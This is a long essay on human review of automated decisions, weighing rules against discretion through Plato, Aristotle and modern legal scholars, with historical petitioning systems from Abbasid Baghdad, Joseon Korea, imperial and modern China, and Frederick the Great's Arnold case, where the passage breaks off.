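# Human appeal and escalation routes for automated decisions

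## What an appeal to a human adds to written rules

Public agencies and companies use computer systems to decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview, a course of treatment or an online account. Some of these systems apply fixed rules written in advance, and others apply models trained on past cases. Many of the organisations that run them let people ask a human to review an unfavourable decision, but lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much that review is worth. Long before computers, Plato and Aristotle both asked whether people fare better under written law or under the judgment of someone who can see the particular case.

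A hypothetical housing allowance stops for anyone who spends more than 28 days of the year abroad, and a computer enforces the rule by reading border records. Ruth, who has not left the country in years, loses her allowance because the border agency filed another woman's trips under her number. Paul loses his because he did spend 41 days abroad. He flew out for a funeral, broke his hip, and was in hospital there until he could travel. The officials who wrote the rule wanted to stop paying people who had moved away, and did not consider that an injury might keep someone abroad.

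Under written rules alone, Ruth and Paul both go without the allowance until somebody repairs the database or rewrites the rule. If a human can review decisions within the rules, the reviewer can correct a wrong fact or a misapplied rule. Ruth gets her money back, but Paul's refusal stands because 41 is over the limit of 28. If the reviewer also has discretion to depart from the rules, they can set a rule aside when it gives an unjust result in the case at hand. Paul might then succeed, but so might a charming claimant with a weaker case.

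These arrangements overlap. A reviewer who reads "abroad" as "living abroad" helps Paul while claiming to follow the rules. A trained model may have only a score and a cut-off, with no written rule to depart from. Discretion then means the power to disregard the score. An organisation that hears no appeals can still test its system, audit its records and amend its rules, and the best defenders of relying on rules alone expect it to.

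### Appeals, escalation and the human's place in the decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or in practice determines, using fixed rules or a trained model. This includes decisions where a clerk signs whatever appears on the screen. The affected person is the one the decision is about, even if, like Ruth, they never used the system.

An appeal is a request by the affected person, or by someone acting for them, that somebody look at a decision again and change it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes this from what computer scientists call recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time and leaves the current decision in place. For example, a rejected job applicant might be told that one more internship would have secured an interview.

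Escalation is a broader term than appeal. It means passing a case to a human or a higher reviewer, whether the person asks for it, a rule requires it or the system triggers it. Bellovin's *Contestability* quotes 2024 White House guidance that told federal agencies to offer "a fallback and escalation system" to people who wanted to appeal an AI-assisted decision.

A human can also take part at different stages. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes a plan in Nevada for a tool that reads hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment-benefit cases and drafts a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. The plan is meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The referee's role is human involvement, which means taking part in the original ruling. Human intervention means reviewing a decision already made,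 with the power to change it. The phrase comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to such intervention in some automated decisions.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) explains why it matters when a human is involved. Humans choose the goal, training data and features of every such system, so a right to "some human element" would guarantee nothing that people do not already have. The right adds something only if a human exercises judgment after the machine has classified the person. Even then, the review may be nominal because the human lacks the time, information or authority to reach a different result. Spending only five minutes on each ruling raises that suspicion. Review by a body independent of the organisation that made the decision, such as a tribunal or an ombudsman, guards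 against a reviewer's loyalty to an employer, but an outsider who sees only the same faulty records will repeat the mistake.

### Three things an appeal can do

The most obvious use of a human appeal is to correct an error. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil: Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost federal housing assistance after failing an automated background check that searched the web for data. The system had flagged her wrongly, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it.

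An appeal can also give the person a hearing, which many people value even when the result stands. *Challenging the Machine*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), treats contestability as a requirement of American constitutional law for a wide range of government decisions. It defines contestability as a right to know why the government is making a decision and a chance to challenge it, "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". Psychological research on procedural justice links a fair hearing with willingness to accept an unwelcome result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) builds on that research to argue that accuracy alone does not lead people to accept a system's authority over them; they also want reasons they can follow and a "credible second look".

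Huq is less sure that a human hearing dignifies anyone. In a mass system, the claimant may meet a hurried official who quickly ranks them, dislikes them, or makes them recite their failings to "a powerful stranger". Some people would rather have the machine decide. This is a reasonable objection to bad hearings, and welfare offices have held many, but it doesn't apply to someone who asks for a hearing because the machine has already refused them.

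Finally, an organisation can learn from appeals that its system is failing. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the basic purposes of contestation. By studying the pattern of challenges, an organisation can find blind spots in a model's design and unintended consequences of its use. If two hundred people in Ruth's position appeal in one month, the border agency has a fault in the way it matches names to numbers. If a dozen hospital patients appeal, the 28-day rule needs a written exception so that future patients in Paul's position do not have to plead for one. Abiri therefore asks for remedies that repair the rules as well as the individual outcomes.

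How much an organisation learns from appeals depends on how consistently its staff record them. A caseworker who fixes Ruth's file without recording the fault helps Ruth but leaves the fault in place for everyone else. Appeals also give a skewed picture of a system's errors, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people it has wronged. *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay in the online magazine Psyche, makes this objection with the example of families who receive a disappointing predicted exam grade. Some can fight it far better than others, so an organisation that learns only from appeals will learn mostly about errors that affect people who are good at contesting them.

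### Plato's doctor and Aristotle's lead ruler

In Plato's dialogue the *Statesman*, a visitor from Elea argues that no law can prescribe exactly what is best for everyone at once. People and their actions differ, and human affairs keep changing, while a law is a single simple rule. He compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody question his orders, even when something better has turned up. He also gives the example of a doctor who leaves written instructions for his patients while he is abroad. If the doctor comes home early and finds their condition has changed, it would be ridiculous for him to insist on the old prescription because he had written it down.

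Plato still defends written law. The doctor may override his own instructions because he knows medicine, but very few rulers have the equivalent knowledge of governing. In a city without such a ruler, the visitor recommends strict obedience to the written laws as the second-best course, because an ignorant official who departs from them for money or as a favour will do more damage than the laws' rigidity.

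Aristotle argues in Book V, chapter 10, of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that all law is general, and that on some matters no general statement can be right in every case. Lawmakers write laws for the usual case, knowing that this leaves some error. He attributes the error to the variety of human conduct, not to the law or its author. He defines equity (*epieikeia*) as the correction of law where its generality makes it fail, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

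He also tells the judge to decide as the lawgiver would have decided if present, and as the lawgiver would have legislated had he known of the case. This test leaves the judge much less freedom than a licence to do whatever seems kind, so a claimant with a weaker case gains nothing by being charming. In Paul's case, the test is whether the officials who wrote the 28-day rule would have excluded a man in a hospital bed, and they almost certainly would not have.

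Book III of Aristotle's *Politics* replies that every human soul has passions, and that anger and appetite distort the judgment of even the best rulers, whereas law is reason without desire. A notice in *Reviews of Political Justice*, on Otto Kirchheimer's 1961 study of political trials, calls this formula Aristotle's "fond delusion", and the people who write and apply laws do have desires of their own. The better part of the passage concerns Plato's doctor. Aristotle observes that doctors have no motive to act against reason out of friendship, because they earn their fee by curing the patient, while officials do many things out of spite or favour. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor would rather take his treatment from the book.

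Both philosophers accept that general rules give the wrong result in some cases. It remains open whether the person correcting a rule has the knowledge and honesty to improve on it. Aristotle's example of the bribed doctor suggests that this depends as much on the reviewer's incentives as on their character.

### The modern case for rules alone

Written rules have advantages that human review can weaken. People can learn the rules in advance and plan around them. Two claimants with the same facts get the same result, regardless of who they are or how they write. Once officials have built the system, each further decision costs very little. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in detail against a general right to a human decision. He focuses on American government agencies that use machine learning, for instance in welfare and bail, and gives several reasons.

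He first argues that on tasks either a person or a trained model can do, the model often makes fewer mistakes, so human review may add more errors than it removes. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a statistical risk tool made its predictions worse. He also points to federal sentencing, where the Supreme Court in 2005 freed judges from binding guidelines, a simple written algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then nearly doubled in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities.

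This evidence bears on discretion more than on appeals. The judges and probation officers were taking part in the original decision and acted on their own view of the person. Nobody had brought them a specific complaint that a record was false. Whether appeals reduce errors depends on who appeals. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer corrects 80 per cent of the wrong refusals that reach her and mistakenly overturns 10 per cent of the sound ones. If everyone appeals, she corrects 40 errors and creates 95, so the total rises from 50 to 105. If 40 of the wrongly refused and only 100 of the others appeal, she corrects 32 and creates 10, so the total falls to 28.

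Suppose *W* people who were wrongly refused and *R* people who were rightly refused appeal, and the reviewer overturns a share *c* of the wrong refusals and a share *e* of the right ones. Review then reduces the number of errors only if *cW* is greater than *eR*. This comparison counts all errors equally, but some usually do more harm than others. Wrongly denying a family rent money usually does more harm than making one undeserved payment, whereas mistakenly releasing someone on bail can lead to a violent crime.

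Huq expects the sorting to go badly because wealth, knowledge and social class will predict who appeals, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell the honest Catherine Taylors from the schemers, whom he names Elizabeth Taylors. Review also costs money that the agency could spend on testing the whole system, and paying a benefit to the wrong person may mean that a needier person goes without. If a model's data omit something that matters, the remedy is better data for everyone, which case-by-case repairs may delay. Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that does not rest on flawed training data, meets the usual performance standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality.

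### The case for a right to contest

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, accept the need for system-wide regulation but argue that individuals should also have a right to challenge automated decisions. American proposals had concentrated on checks before a system goes into use. Kaminski and Urban think this right belongs to the American tradition of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and that lawmakers can adapt it to machines. Their argument weakens the choice Huq poses between repairing the case and repairing the system. An auditor who samples the border database may find that 99 per cent of its entries are right, but Ruth knows that hers is wrong and has a strong reason to say so.

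They also show that "a right to contest" can mean very different things. Their scheme has two axes. The first runs from rules, which fix details such as notice and deadlines in advance, to standards, which leave the details for someone to work out later. The second runs from bare procedure to substantive rights, which give the challenger grounds on which to win. Existing law offers several kinds of model, including the American procedures for disputing a credit card charge or a copyright takedown, and the European right to have search engines remove certain results about oneself. Huq's worry about articulate complainers applies less where the law fixes simple steps and clear grounds than where it leaves people to improvise.

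Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human judgment on the ground of individual justice, which Binns takes to require assessing each case on its own merits, "without comparison to or generalization from previous cases". A trained model generalises from previous cases by design, so making it more accurate would not enable it to meet this requirement. Binns concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this kind of justice. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms in court draw their authority from knowledge of populations, while the law has traditionally claimed to look closely at the individual.

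Huq replies that human officials generalise too, that a machine can take in individual evidence, and that governments require seat belts and vaccines on the basis of population statistics without wronging anybody. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) respond to the broader argument that human judgment is too flawed to be worth keeping. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that this argument leaves out. Binns sees a drawback in his own position, since applying human judgment to only some cases creates an inequality between the people who receive it and those who do not.

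The sharpest disagreement is over Paul's case. Huq argues that when lawmakers choose a closed rule over an open standard, they have already decided that unexpected facts do not count, so a reviewer has little to add. Aristotle would answer that the lawmakers decided nothing about broken hips, because they never thought of them. Huq also holds that machines should not take decisions with an ethical component, and whether to apply a rule about emigrants to a man in a hospital bed is surely such a decision. His argument is therefore stronger against human review of statistical predictions than against a narrow power to depart from a rule that has produced an unintended result, although he would add that nobody has a *right* to mercy.

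Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further than Huq in concluding that the right has failed both to guarantee accuracy and to protect dignity, and calls for other legal mechanisms to foster human agency. Huq was writing about tools that sort people into classes, but current language models can read Paul's letter, work out what the 28-day rule was for and draft a reasoned exception, much as Nevada planned to have software draft its benefit rulings. Because a machine can now follow Paul's story, an argument for sending his case to a human has to rest on who should have the authority to set a public rule aside, and who will answer for it if the exception turns out to be a favour.

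## Petitions to rulers in Baghdad, Seoul and Beijing

For most of recorded history, a king or emperor held the authority to set a public rule aside, and people who believed an official had wronged them tried to reach him directly. The Roman historian Cassius Dio, in *Roman History* (Loeb edition, 1925), describes a woman who called out a request to the emperor Hadrian as he passed on a journey. He told her, "I haven't time." She shouted back, "Cease, then, being emperor", and he turned round and gave her a hearing.

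Dio wrote roughly a century after Hadrian, who reigned from 117 to 138. Plutarch tells the same story about Demetrius, a Macedonian king who lived some four hundred years before Hadrian, and medieval writers transferred it to Trajan, Hadrian's predecessor. Because the same story is told about three rulers, it is poor evidence that any of them stopped on the road, though it suggests that readers over many centuries expected a ruler to hear complaints.

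Even if the encounter took place, Dio does not record what the woman wanted or whether she got it, and there is no count of the people Hadrian rode past. Other passages in Dio show how much a petitioner depended on the emperor's mood. Hadrian honoured a herald who had tactfully softened one of his orders, but he put the architect Apollodorus to death over blunt remarks about a temple design. He also refused some requests on legal grounds. When a crowd demanded freedom for a charioteer, he replied on a notice board that they had no right to ask him to free another man's slave.

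### The grievance courts of the Abbasid caliphs

Regular sessions make access to a ruler depend less on luck. The Abbasid caliphs, a dynasty that took power in 750 and soon ruled from Baghdad, held public hearings for complaints known as *maẓālim*, or "wrongs". The first systematic accounts date from the eleventh century. One, by the jurist al-Māwardī, is available in English as *A Translation of al-Māwardī's Chapter on the Maẓālim Tribunal* (2025). It describes how the hearings ought to work, and actual practice did not always match.

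Most disputes went to a *qāḍī*, a judge of religious law. The plaintiff normally had to bring two honourable witnesses, and the judge relied on the ruler's men to carry out some of his judgments (Tillier 2014, *Courts*). Someone robbed by a governor was unlikely to succeed in his court.

The grievance court existed largely for complaints against powerful people. Al-Māwardī lists ten kinds of cases, beginning with governors who oppress their subjects, tax collectors who take too much and government scribes who falsify accounts. He tells the presiding magistrate to investigate these three even if nobody has complained. The list also includes unpaid salaries and pensions, land that officials or strongmen have seized, and judgments that a judge was too weak to enforce.

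The magistrate should announce a fixed day so that people know when to come. He needs guards, judges, jurists to advise on hard points, secretaries to record what passes between the parties, and witnesses to certify the ruling. He can do much that an ordinary judge cannot, such as send for witnesses himself, hear people of uncertain reputation, take his time over an obscure case, and detain a party who is plainly lying. He can also frighten either side into telling the truth.

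Some of the rules helped complainants who had less proof than the official they accused. If officials had seized land for the state, the owner needed no witnesses, because an entry in the government's records was enough. Al-Māwardī gives the example of ʿUmar II, a caliph of the earlier Umayyad dynasty. A man from Yemen complained that a previous caliph had taken his property. ʿUmar sent for the register, found the entry, had it struck out and returned the property with double its revenue.

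Another rule covers a humble claimant with no proof who accuses an influential man of taking his house. The magistrate should consider that such a timid person would be unlikely to bring the claim without cause. He should therefore press the defendant and inquire further, although he may not decide the case for that reason alone. Huq worried that a reviewer cannot tell honest claimants from schemers. Al-Māwardī's magistrate has the same difficulty, but a claimant's timidity gives him a reason to look harder at some claims.

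It is less clear how far the magistrate could depart from the rules. Al-Māwardī lets him choose any outcome that religious law permits, whereas a judge must keep to what it strictly requires. Tillier describes a looser practice, in which a ruler could decide by equity or by the interests of the state. Al-Māwardī's stories include good and bad uses of this freedom. The caliph al-Muhtadī, who reigned in 869 and 870, heard complaints about extra tax being collected in fractions of coins. An adviser warned that ending the practice would cost twelve million dirhams a year, and al-Muhtadī ended it for everyone. A century earlier, al-Manṣūr had ordered a flogging for scribes who falsified records, then let them go because one of them recited a graceful poem under the lash.

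In another story, a widow in rags approached the caliph al-Maʾmūn (reigned 813–833) as he left his Sunday session and told him that a powerful man had taken her land. He told her to come back on a hearing day. When she did, he asked where her opponent was, and she named the caliph's son al-ʿAbbās, who was sitting beside him. The caliph had an official hear the case in his presence. When a chamberlain rebuked the widow for raising her voice, the caliph told him to leave her alone. She got her land back. Al-Māwardī approves of the procedure. Someone else had to weigh the evidence because a father could not properly rule in his son's favour, but only the caliph was strong enough to make his son obey.

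This worked because the caliph was willing to see his own family lose. When people from the Marghāb river, near Basra, claimed land from the caliph al-Mahdī, however, neither he nor his son al-Hādī gave it up. Under the next caliph, Hārūn al-Rashīd, they took the complaint to the grievance court, where the vizier Jaʿfar presided, but al-Rashīd still kept the land. They recovered it only when Jaʿfar bought it from him for 20,000 dirhams and gave it to them.

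Tillier (2014), in *Judicial Authority and Qāḍīs' Autonomy under the Abbasids*, observes that stories of rulers who submitted entirely to the law became a political model in Arabic literature. The widow's case reads like one of them and deserves the same caution as Dio's anecdote. The Marghāb story is a little more credible because it is less flattering to the caliphs.

### From the caliph to his delegates

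Few caliphs heard complaints in person. Al-Mahdī and al-Hādī did so in the late eighth century, and al-Māwardī names al-Muhtadī as the last caliph to preside over the court. According to Tillier, viziers then heard most complaints, and sultans, governors and military officers took over from the eleventh century as the court became more bureaucratic. In 918 the mother of the caliph al-Muqtadir put her steward, a woman named Thumal, in charge of the hearings. Thumal became popular by lowering the cost of bringing a case.

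A complainant's rank affected who heard the case. Al-Māwardī advises a magistrate of high standing to deal with eminent parties himself, let his judge hear people of middle rank in his presence, and send obscure people to the judge at some distance from him.

He also explains that an order to "judge between them" gives a delegate power to rule, whereas an order to "look into the issue between them" does not, because it might mean only that he should mediate. An official told to investigate must report back to the magistrate, but one told to mediate need not. Anyone who passes a complaint down a hierarchy has to settle whether the recipient may rule on it and whether he must report back, and Chinese officials nine centuries later often left these points unsettled.

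Rulers also used the hearings for their own purposes. Tillier (2009), in *Qāḍīs and the political use of the maẓālim jurisdiction under the ʿAbbāsids*, finds that the hearings in the towns of Iraq were probably temporary mandates, which caliphs issued mainly in times of crisis. Caliphs could also use them against a judge who had grown too independent, so going over a judge's head could mean taking a case to someone less independent. During the *miḥna*, an inquisition into whether judges accepted the official doctrine that God had created the Qur'an, the authorities left Damascus without a judge and appointed only grievance officials. They had done the same in Egypt shortly before, after a judge protested against the caliph's choice of governor. When a new judge took office there in 832, he revoked many of the grievance official's rulings.

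The hearings did not end the abuses either. *Embezzlement and reimbursement* (2011) describes extortion of taxpayers, embezzlement and bribery as structural in the Abbasid administration of the early tenth century, even though contemporaries condemned these practices and the caliph had institutions to respond to them.

### Felt injustice and the petition drum in Joseon Korea

In Korea under the Joseon dynasty (1392–1910), people of either sex and any status could petition the king about a grievance that the lower courts had not remedied, according to *Legal Disputes, Women's Legal Voice, and Petitioning Rights in Late Joseon Korea*. This right rested on the Confucian idea that a king's mandate depended on his listening to his people's grievances.

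Koreans used the word *won* for the distress of someone who had suffered an injustice. Judges often tried to relieve it as well as settle the dispute, but the law prevailed when it conflicted with this aim. Rulers believed that too much *won* could cause disorder or even natural disasters. In July 1402, King Taejong blamed a drought on slow appeals in the municipal courts and ordered magistrates to deal with them quickly.

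A year earlier, Taejong's government had installed a petition drum, which people could beat if the county, provincial and capital courts had failed to address their grievance. Taejong also wanted his subjects to use it to report treason.

For some time the state forbade people to use these procedures to accuse their county magistrate, the official closest to them. The magistrate represented the king, and the state treated accusing one's ruler, father or master as an absolute crime. King Sejong thought the resulting resentment was weakening the credibility of his rule, and in 1433 he allowed complaints against magistrates. To placate his advisers, he exempted the magistrates from punishment.

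People of low status used the law. A slave named Malgŭm accused one of her late husband's male relatives of forging a document to take land she had inherited. The magistrate investigated, confirmed the forgery, ordered the man's arrest and returned the land. *Malgŭm's Lawsuit*, an illustrated retelling that draws on the work of the historian Jisoo Kim, presents the case as proof that female slaves had the same capacity for legal representation as anyone else. Because a magistrate decided the case, it is evidence about the courts in general, not about appeals to the king. George Washington University's *The Emotions of Justice* (2016), a notice of Kim's book, describes her argument that the Joseon judicial system both discriminated between subjects and reduced that discrimination.

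The Asia Business Daily's *The Voice of a Woman Who Stood Proud Before Power* reports on research into the court's daily records, which contain 4,427 petitions to the king. Women brought 405 of them, about one in eleven, and commoner women petitioned three times as often as aristocratic women. The newspaper dates the records from 1752 to 1910, but it also averages the women's petitions over King Jeongjo's 25-year reign, so the whole count may come from his reign.

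Jeongjo, who reigned from 1776 to 1800, listened to more petitioners than other kings of the period. He heard 3,355 appeals from ordinary people on his journeys, an average of 51 a trip, so each petitioner could expect little of his attention.

### Masters of requests in Europe

From the late Middle Ages, European monarchs appointed officials called masters of requests to deal with petitions before they reached the throne. These officials presented petitions and pleas for mercy to a high court, a royal council or the monarch. They began as members of the royal household, hardly distinct from the king's secretaries, and gained influence because they could give people access to him. In Scotland they sifted the petitions that went to the Privy Council.

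Having officials screen petitions saved the ruler's time, but it gave the petitioner another person to persuade, and the ruler might never learn of a petition that an official had put aside. In some countries these officials eventually took on judicial work. English masters of requests became judges in a Court of Requests, and France still has *maîtres des requêtes*, who prepare cases for its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État. Litigants before such bodies have less chance of winning a ruler's pity, but they do not have to approach him on the road to be heard.

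### Capital appeals and xinfang offices in China

Under China's Ming and Qing dynasties (1368–1911), a person who thought a local magistrate had decided wrongly could appeal to one superior after another and finally travel to the capital, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Petitioning System*. There the appellant could bang a "grievance drum" outside the censorate, which investigated officials, or outside the headquarters of the capital's police. Kneeling at the palace gate to appeal to the emperor himself was illegal, though emperors tended to sympathise with people who appealed. In the last years of the Qing, appeals became too numerous for the institutions to handle, and local officials tried to obstruct petitioners to cover up local problems.

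The Communist Party set up its own petitioning system in the early 1950s. Its offices are called *xinfang*, meaning "letters and visits". By 2005 every government from county level upwards had to have one, and courts, prosecutors and local congresses had them too. The offices accepted complaints about anything from minor bureaucratic faults to police torture. An office was supposed to review each complaint, investigate it or refer it to another agency, and issue a letter about it. The 2005 regulations allowed 60 days for this, with 30 more for complex cases.

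Human Rights Watch treats China's *xinfang* (petition) offices as descendants of the imperial system. Zhang (2009) disagrees in *Why the Chinese Public Prefer Administrative Petitioning over Litigation*, arguing that the Qing capital appeals were a judicial system, whereas no law expressly fixes how a *xinfang* office must handle a petition. On Zhang's account, petitioners no longer have a body at the top whose job is to decide their case.

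The available figures date from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Carl Minzner, a law professor, told a Washington roundtable in December 2009 that Party and government offices from county level upwards received about 11.5 million petitions in 2003, roughly twice the number of cases in the courts (Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *China's Citizen Complaint System*, 2010). An earlier notice from the same US government commission, *Chinese Petitioning System Offers a Dysfunctional Alternative to the Rule of Law* (2004), gives more than 10 million petitions and 6 million court cases for 2003. The difference was much larger in disputes with the state itself, for which Zhang gives a figure of perhaps four or five million petitions a year between 1996 and 2004, against about 100,000 lawsuits.

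No ruler could hear so many people. If King Jeongjo had travelled every day and heard 51 petitions on each journey, he would have needed more than 600 years to hear the Chinese petitions of 2003.

A Chinese Academy of Social Sciences survey, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that petitioners in Beijing had visited an average of six offices there, and some as many as eighteen. Yu Jianrong, who conducted the survey, also found that officials addressed fewer than 0.2 per cent of individual petitions. The South China Morning Post's *A blow to justice* expresses this estimate as a one-in-500 chance of getting a complaint resolved.

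Yu surveyed people who had already travelled to Beijing, so the estimate probably covers complaints that local offices had failed to settle, and the share for all petitions may have been higher. The estimate also differs from a reversal rate, which would count only decided appeals.

Official figures from the period are far more favourable and harder to interpret. During a 2005 campaign against police abuse, the government reported that by the end of May police bureaus had heard over 47,000 petitions and "solved completely" 7,695 of them, about 16 per cent. By late July they had received 140,000 and "successfully solved" 104,439, about 75 per cent. As Human Rights Watch points out, the government defined neither phrase, and officials may simply have closed some of the files.

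### Letters that bound nobody

Most *xinfang* offices had little power to resolve grievances themselves. A national office would typically send a form letter asking local officials to "investigate" or "take care of" the case, but the officials could ignore it. Human Rights Watch documented the cases of 49 petitioners, eight of whom had received such a letter. Only one of the eight got his case resolved as a result, after he and his neighbours had threatened the local official with violence. Another man, Mao, had more than twenty letters from the Supreme People's Court, all with the same message.

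A letter from a national office could also send the complaint back to people who had already rejected it. One man's son had died in police custody with stab wounds and bruises on his body. The father sued and lost at every level up to the provincial high court, then petitioned in Beijing until a national office gave him a letter asking the provincial court to investigate. In another case, a national office referred a complaint of retaliation to the provincial police, who sent it on to the city police. An officer there told the petitioner that the police had already dealt with the matter and would eventually arrest him.

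These letters failed al-Māwardī's standard for delegation because they did not clearly order anyone to rule, and the national office could not reliably make the local official report back. A petitioner might collect many of them and still have received only nominal review.

Local officials also had reasons to keep people away from Beijing. Higher Party authorities set targets for them, including targets for public order, and commonly measured public order by counting petitions. Minzner described the penalties in Anhui Province to the commission. An official received a warning if 50 or more people from his area took a mass petition to the provincial capital, or 20 or more took one to Beijing. His superiors suspended him if the number reached 100 in the provincial capital or 30 in Beijing.

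An official facing these penalties could settle people's grievances or stop them from travelling, and stopping them was often easier. The South China Morning Post describes "retrievers" as plain-clothes officials and hired thugs who waited outside the Beijing offices, seized petitioners from their own districts and drove them home in vans. Some petitioners told Human Rights Watch that they were afraid to go home because they expected retaliation. The 2005 regulations set disciplinary or criminal penalties for retaliation, but four years later Minzner was still describing local officials who used thugs and kidnapping to protect their careers. King Sejong's decision to exempt magistrates from punishment gave them less reason to silence petitioners, though it seems weak compared with the Anhui rules.

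The targets did give large groups some bargaining power. In 2006, after Anhui's high court denied them back wages, 70 migrant workers surrounded the provincial Party headquarters. The next day, Party leaders arranged compensation on terms that technically violated the court's decision. The workers may have deserved the money, but a single worker with an equally good claim would probably have got nothing. The leaders had also overridden a court to satisfy the people in front of them, as Frederick II of Prussia did for a miller named Arnold.

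### Why people petitioned anyway

Minzner argues that people petitioned because they had no better option, since the Party officials they were complaining about also had influence over the local courts. Zhang argues that suing was much more likely to succeed than petitioning. He suggests that people avoided lawsuits against the state because the law required a public trial and barred judges from mediating, while many Chinese litigants expected a judge to reconcile the parties.

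Both explanations have to fit a survey reported in the commission's 2004 notice, in which two-thirds of petitioners in Beijing had already sued. If the petition offices received cases that the courts had failed to resolve, their low success rate partly reflects harder cases, and Zhang's comparison is weaker evidence against them than it first appears.

Petitions could also benefit people other than the petitioner. When al-Muhtadī abolished the coin charge after hearing complaints, he helped taxpayers who had not petitioned him. Complaints from subjects could also inform a ruler of problems his governors might not report. Al-Mahdī once instructed the judge of Basra to investigate wrongs against its people, listen to their representatives and report back in writing. *The Contribution of Early Islamic Rulers to Adjudication* argues that the *maẓālim* courts contributed to political and economic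 stability, as well as to justice, by allowing ordinary subjects to complain about the ruling elite.

But the ruler decides what to do with the information. Taejong wanted reports of treason, and the Communist Party used petitions to help consolidate its control. Minzner told the commission that the *xinfang* offices existed mainly to bring senior officials into disputes that threatened public order, such as a sit-in by 200 laid-off workers. Officials had little reason to act on a sound complaint from a farmer with no supporters.

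The best argument for petitioning is that it was open to people who could not easily use a court. A Chinese lawyer told Human Rights Watch that farmers might understand nothing about the legal system but "just know this: they can petition." The commoner women in the Joseon records had also found a procedure they could use. Petitioning did not guarantee a remedy. ʿUmar II could help the man from Yemen because he had the register and the authority to change it, but a clerk at a reception window in Beijing usually had neither.

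The offer of an appeal harmed some people. More than 91 per cent of the petitioners in Yu's survey said they would never give up, even if they saw no results. Many long-term petitioners believed they would get a fair hearing if they could find a senior enough official. Some had spent their families' savings and could not face going home without success. A clear, final refusal would have been a bitter disappointment, but it might have spared them years of waiting in Beijing for a decision that no office there had the power to make.

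## Frederick the Great and the miller Arnold

Frederick II, who ruled Prussia from 1740 to 1786, overrode his own courts in 1779 to help a miller named Christian Arnold. He believed the judges had favoured a nobleman over a peasant, and sent several of them to prison. Thomas Carlyle tells the story in his Victorian biography of the king, which is available from Project Gutenberg. Carlyle admired Frederick and took his side, so the details he gives that count against the king deserve some trust.

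### The carp ponds and the unpaid rent

In 1762 Arnold took over his father's watermill on a small stream near the Oder, in what is now western Poland. He and his wife Rosine held it on a hereditary lease from Count von Schmettau and owed him 10 taler and some grain each year. From 1770 a nobleman upstream, von Gersdorf, drew water from the stream to fill his carp ponds. The Arnolds said their mill had become almost useless, especially in summer, and they stopped paying the rent.

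Schmettau told them to take their complaint about the water to Gersdorf. In 1773 he sued them for the arrears in his own manorial court, where his legal officer, Schlecker, sat as judge. Schlecker ordered the Arnolds to pay or leave. When they refused, the court seized their five cows for a time and jailed Arnold twice, for seven weeks and then for three. In September 1778 it auctioned the mill for 600 taler. The buyer soon sold it to Gersdorf, whom the Arnolds blamed for their ruin.

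The Arnolds had meanwhile sued Schmettau in the provincial court at Küstrin, asking it to suspend the rent until the water returned. According to Splice Today's *A Prussian Legal Tangle* (2025), their lease excused payment in case of fire, pestilence or war, and it was debatable whether a neighbour's ponds counted as any of these. The court dismissed the suit in January 1776 because a landlord was not responsible for his neighbour's actions. The Kammergericht, the high court in Berlin, upheld the ruling later that year. A claim against Gersdorf also faced an obstacle, because a deed of 1566 allowed him to make a pond.

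Both rulings could be correct in law and still leave the Arnolds without a mill. Prince Leopold of Brunswick, the king's nephew and commander of the regiment in which Arnold's brother served, took the matter to Maximilian von Fürst, the chancellor and head of the judiciary. In Carlyle's paraphrase, Leopold granted that Schmettau had a right to his rent and Gersdorf to his pond, but thought the result lacked equity and asked for a commission of neutral outsiders. Fürst rebuffed him.

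### A colonel and a lawyer inspect the stream

Rosine Arnold had been petitioning Frederick since 1775 to have soldiers investigate. In August 1779 the king gave her husband an audience at Potsdam, and the next day he ordered an inquiry by an army officer, Colonel von Heucking, and a member of the Küstrin court. The court chose a judge named Neumann. The two men inspected the site and heard witnesses. Heucking reported that Arnold had lost water and been wronged, while Neumann found nothing to correct in the earlier rulings.

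Neumann later alleged that Colonel Heucking had arrived with his mind made up and had warned him that the king already held an opinion and that resisting it would only bring trouble. Neumann had his own court's reputation to defend, and Heucking's report is lost, so nobody can now compare it with the Küstrin judges' report. Frederick forwarded Heucking's report to Berlin as an impartial account on 27 September, the same day the judges signed theirs, without comparing the two.

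Under pressure from the king, the Küstrin court sent out more investigators, including a hydraulic expert who partly disagreed with the lawyers. In October it ruled for Gersdorf and admitted one small error, over the value of some grain left in the mill at the sale. Frederick then ordered the Kammergericht to hear an appeal without delay. The judge Rannsleben received the papers on 7 December, worked through the night and read out his conclusions the next day. The court confirmed the Küstrin rulings. At least three commissions had examined the stream by then, but Carlyle, who had read through the pleadings, complains that nobody had established how much water Arnold lost.

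### 11 December 1779

Frederick summoned Fürst and the three judges he supposed had drafted the judgment. But seven judges had sat on the case, and Rannsleben had drafted the judgment alone. The court's president sent Rannsleben with two colleagues, Friedel and Graun. The president chose Graun over another judge only because Graun had signed the judgment and the king might ask to see the original.

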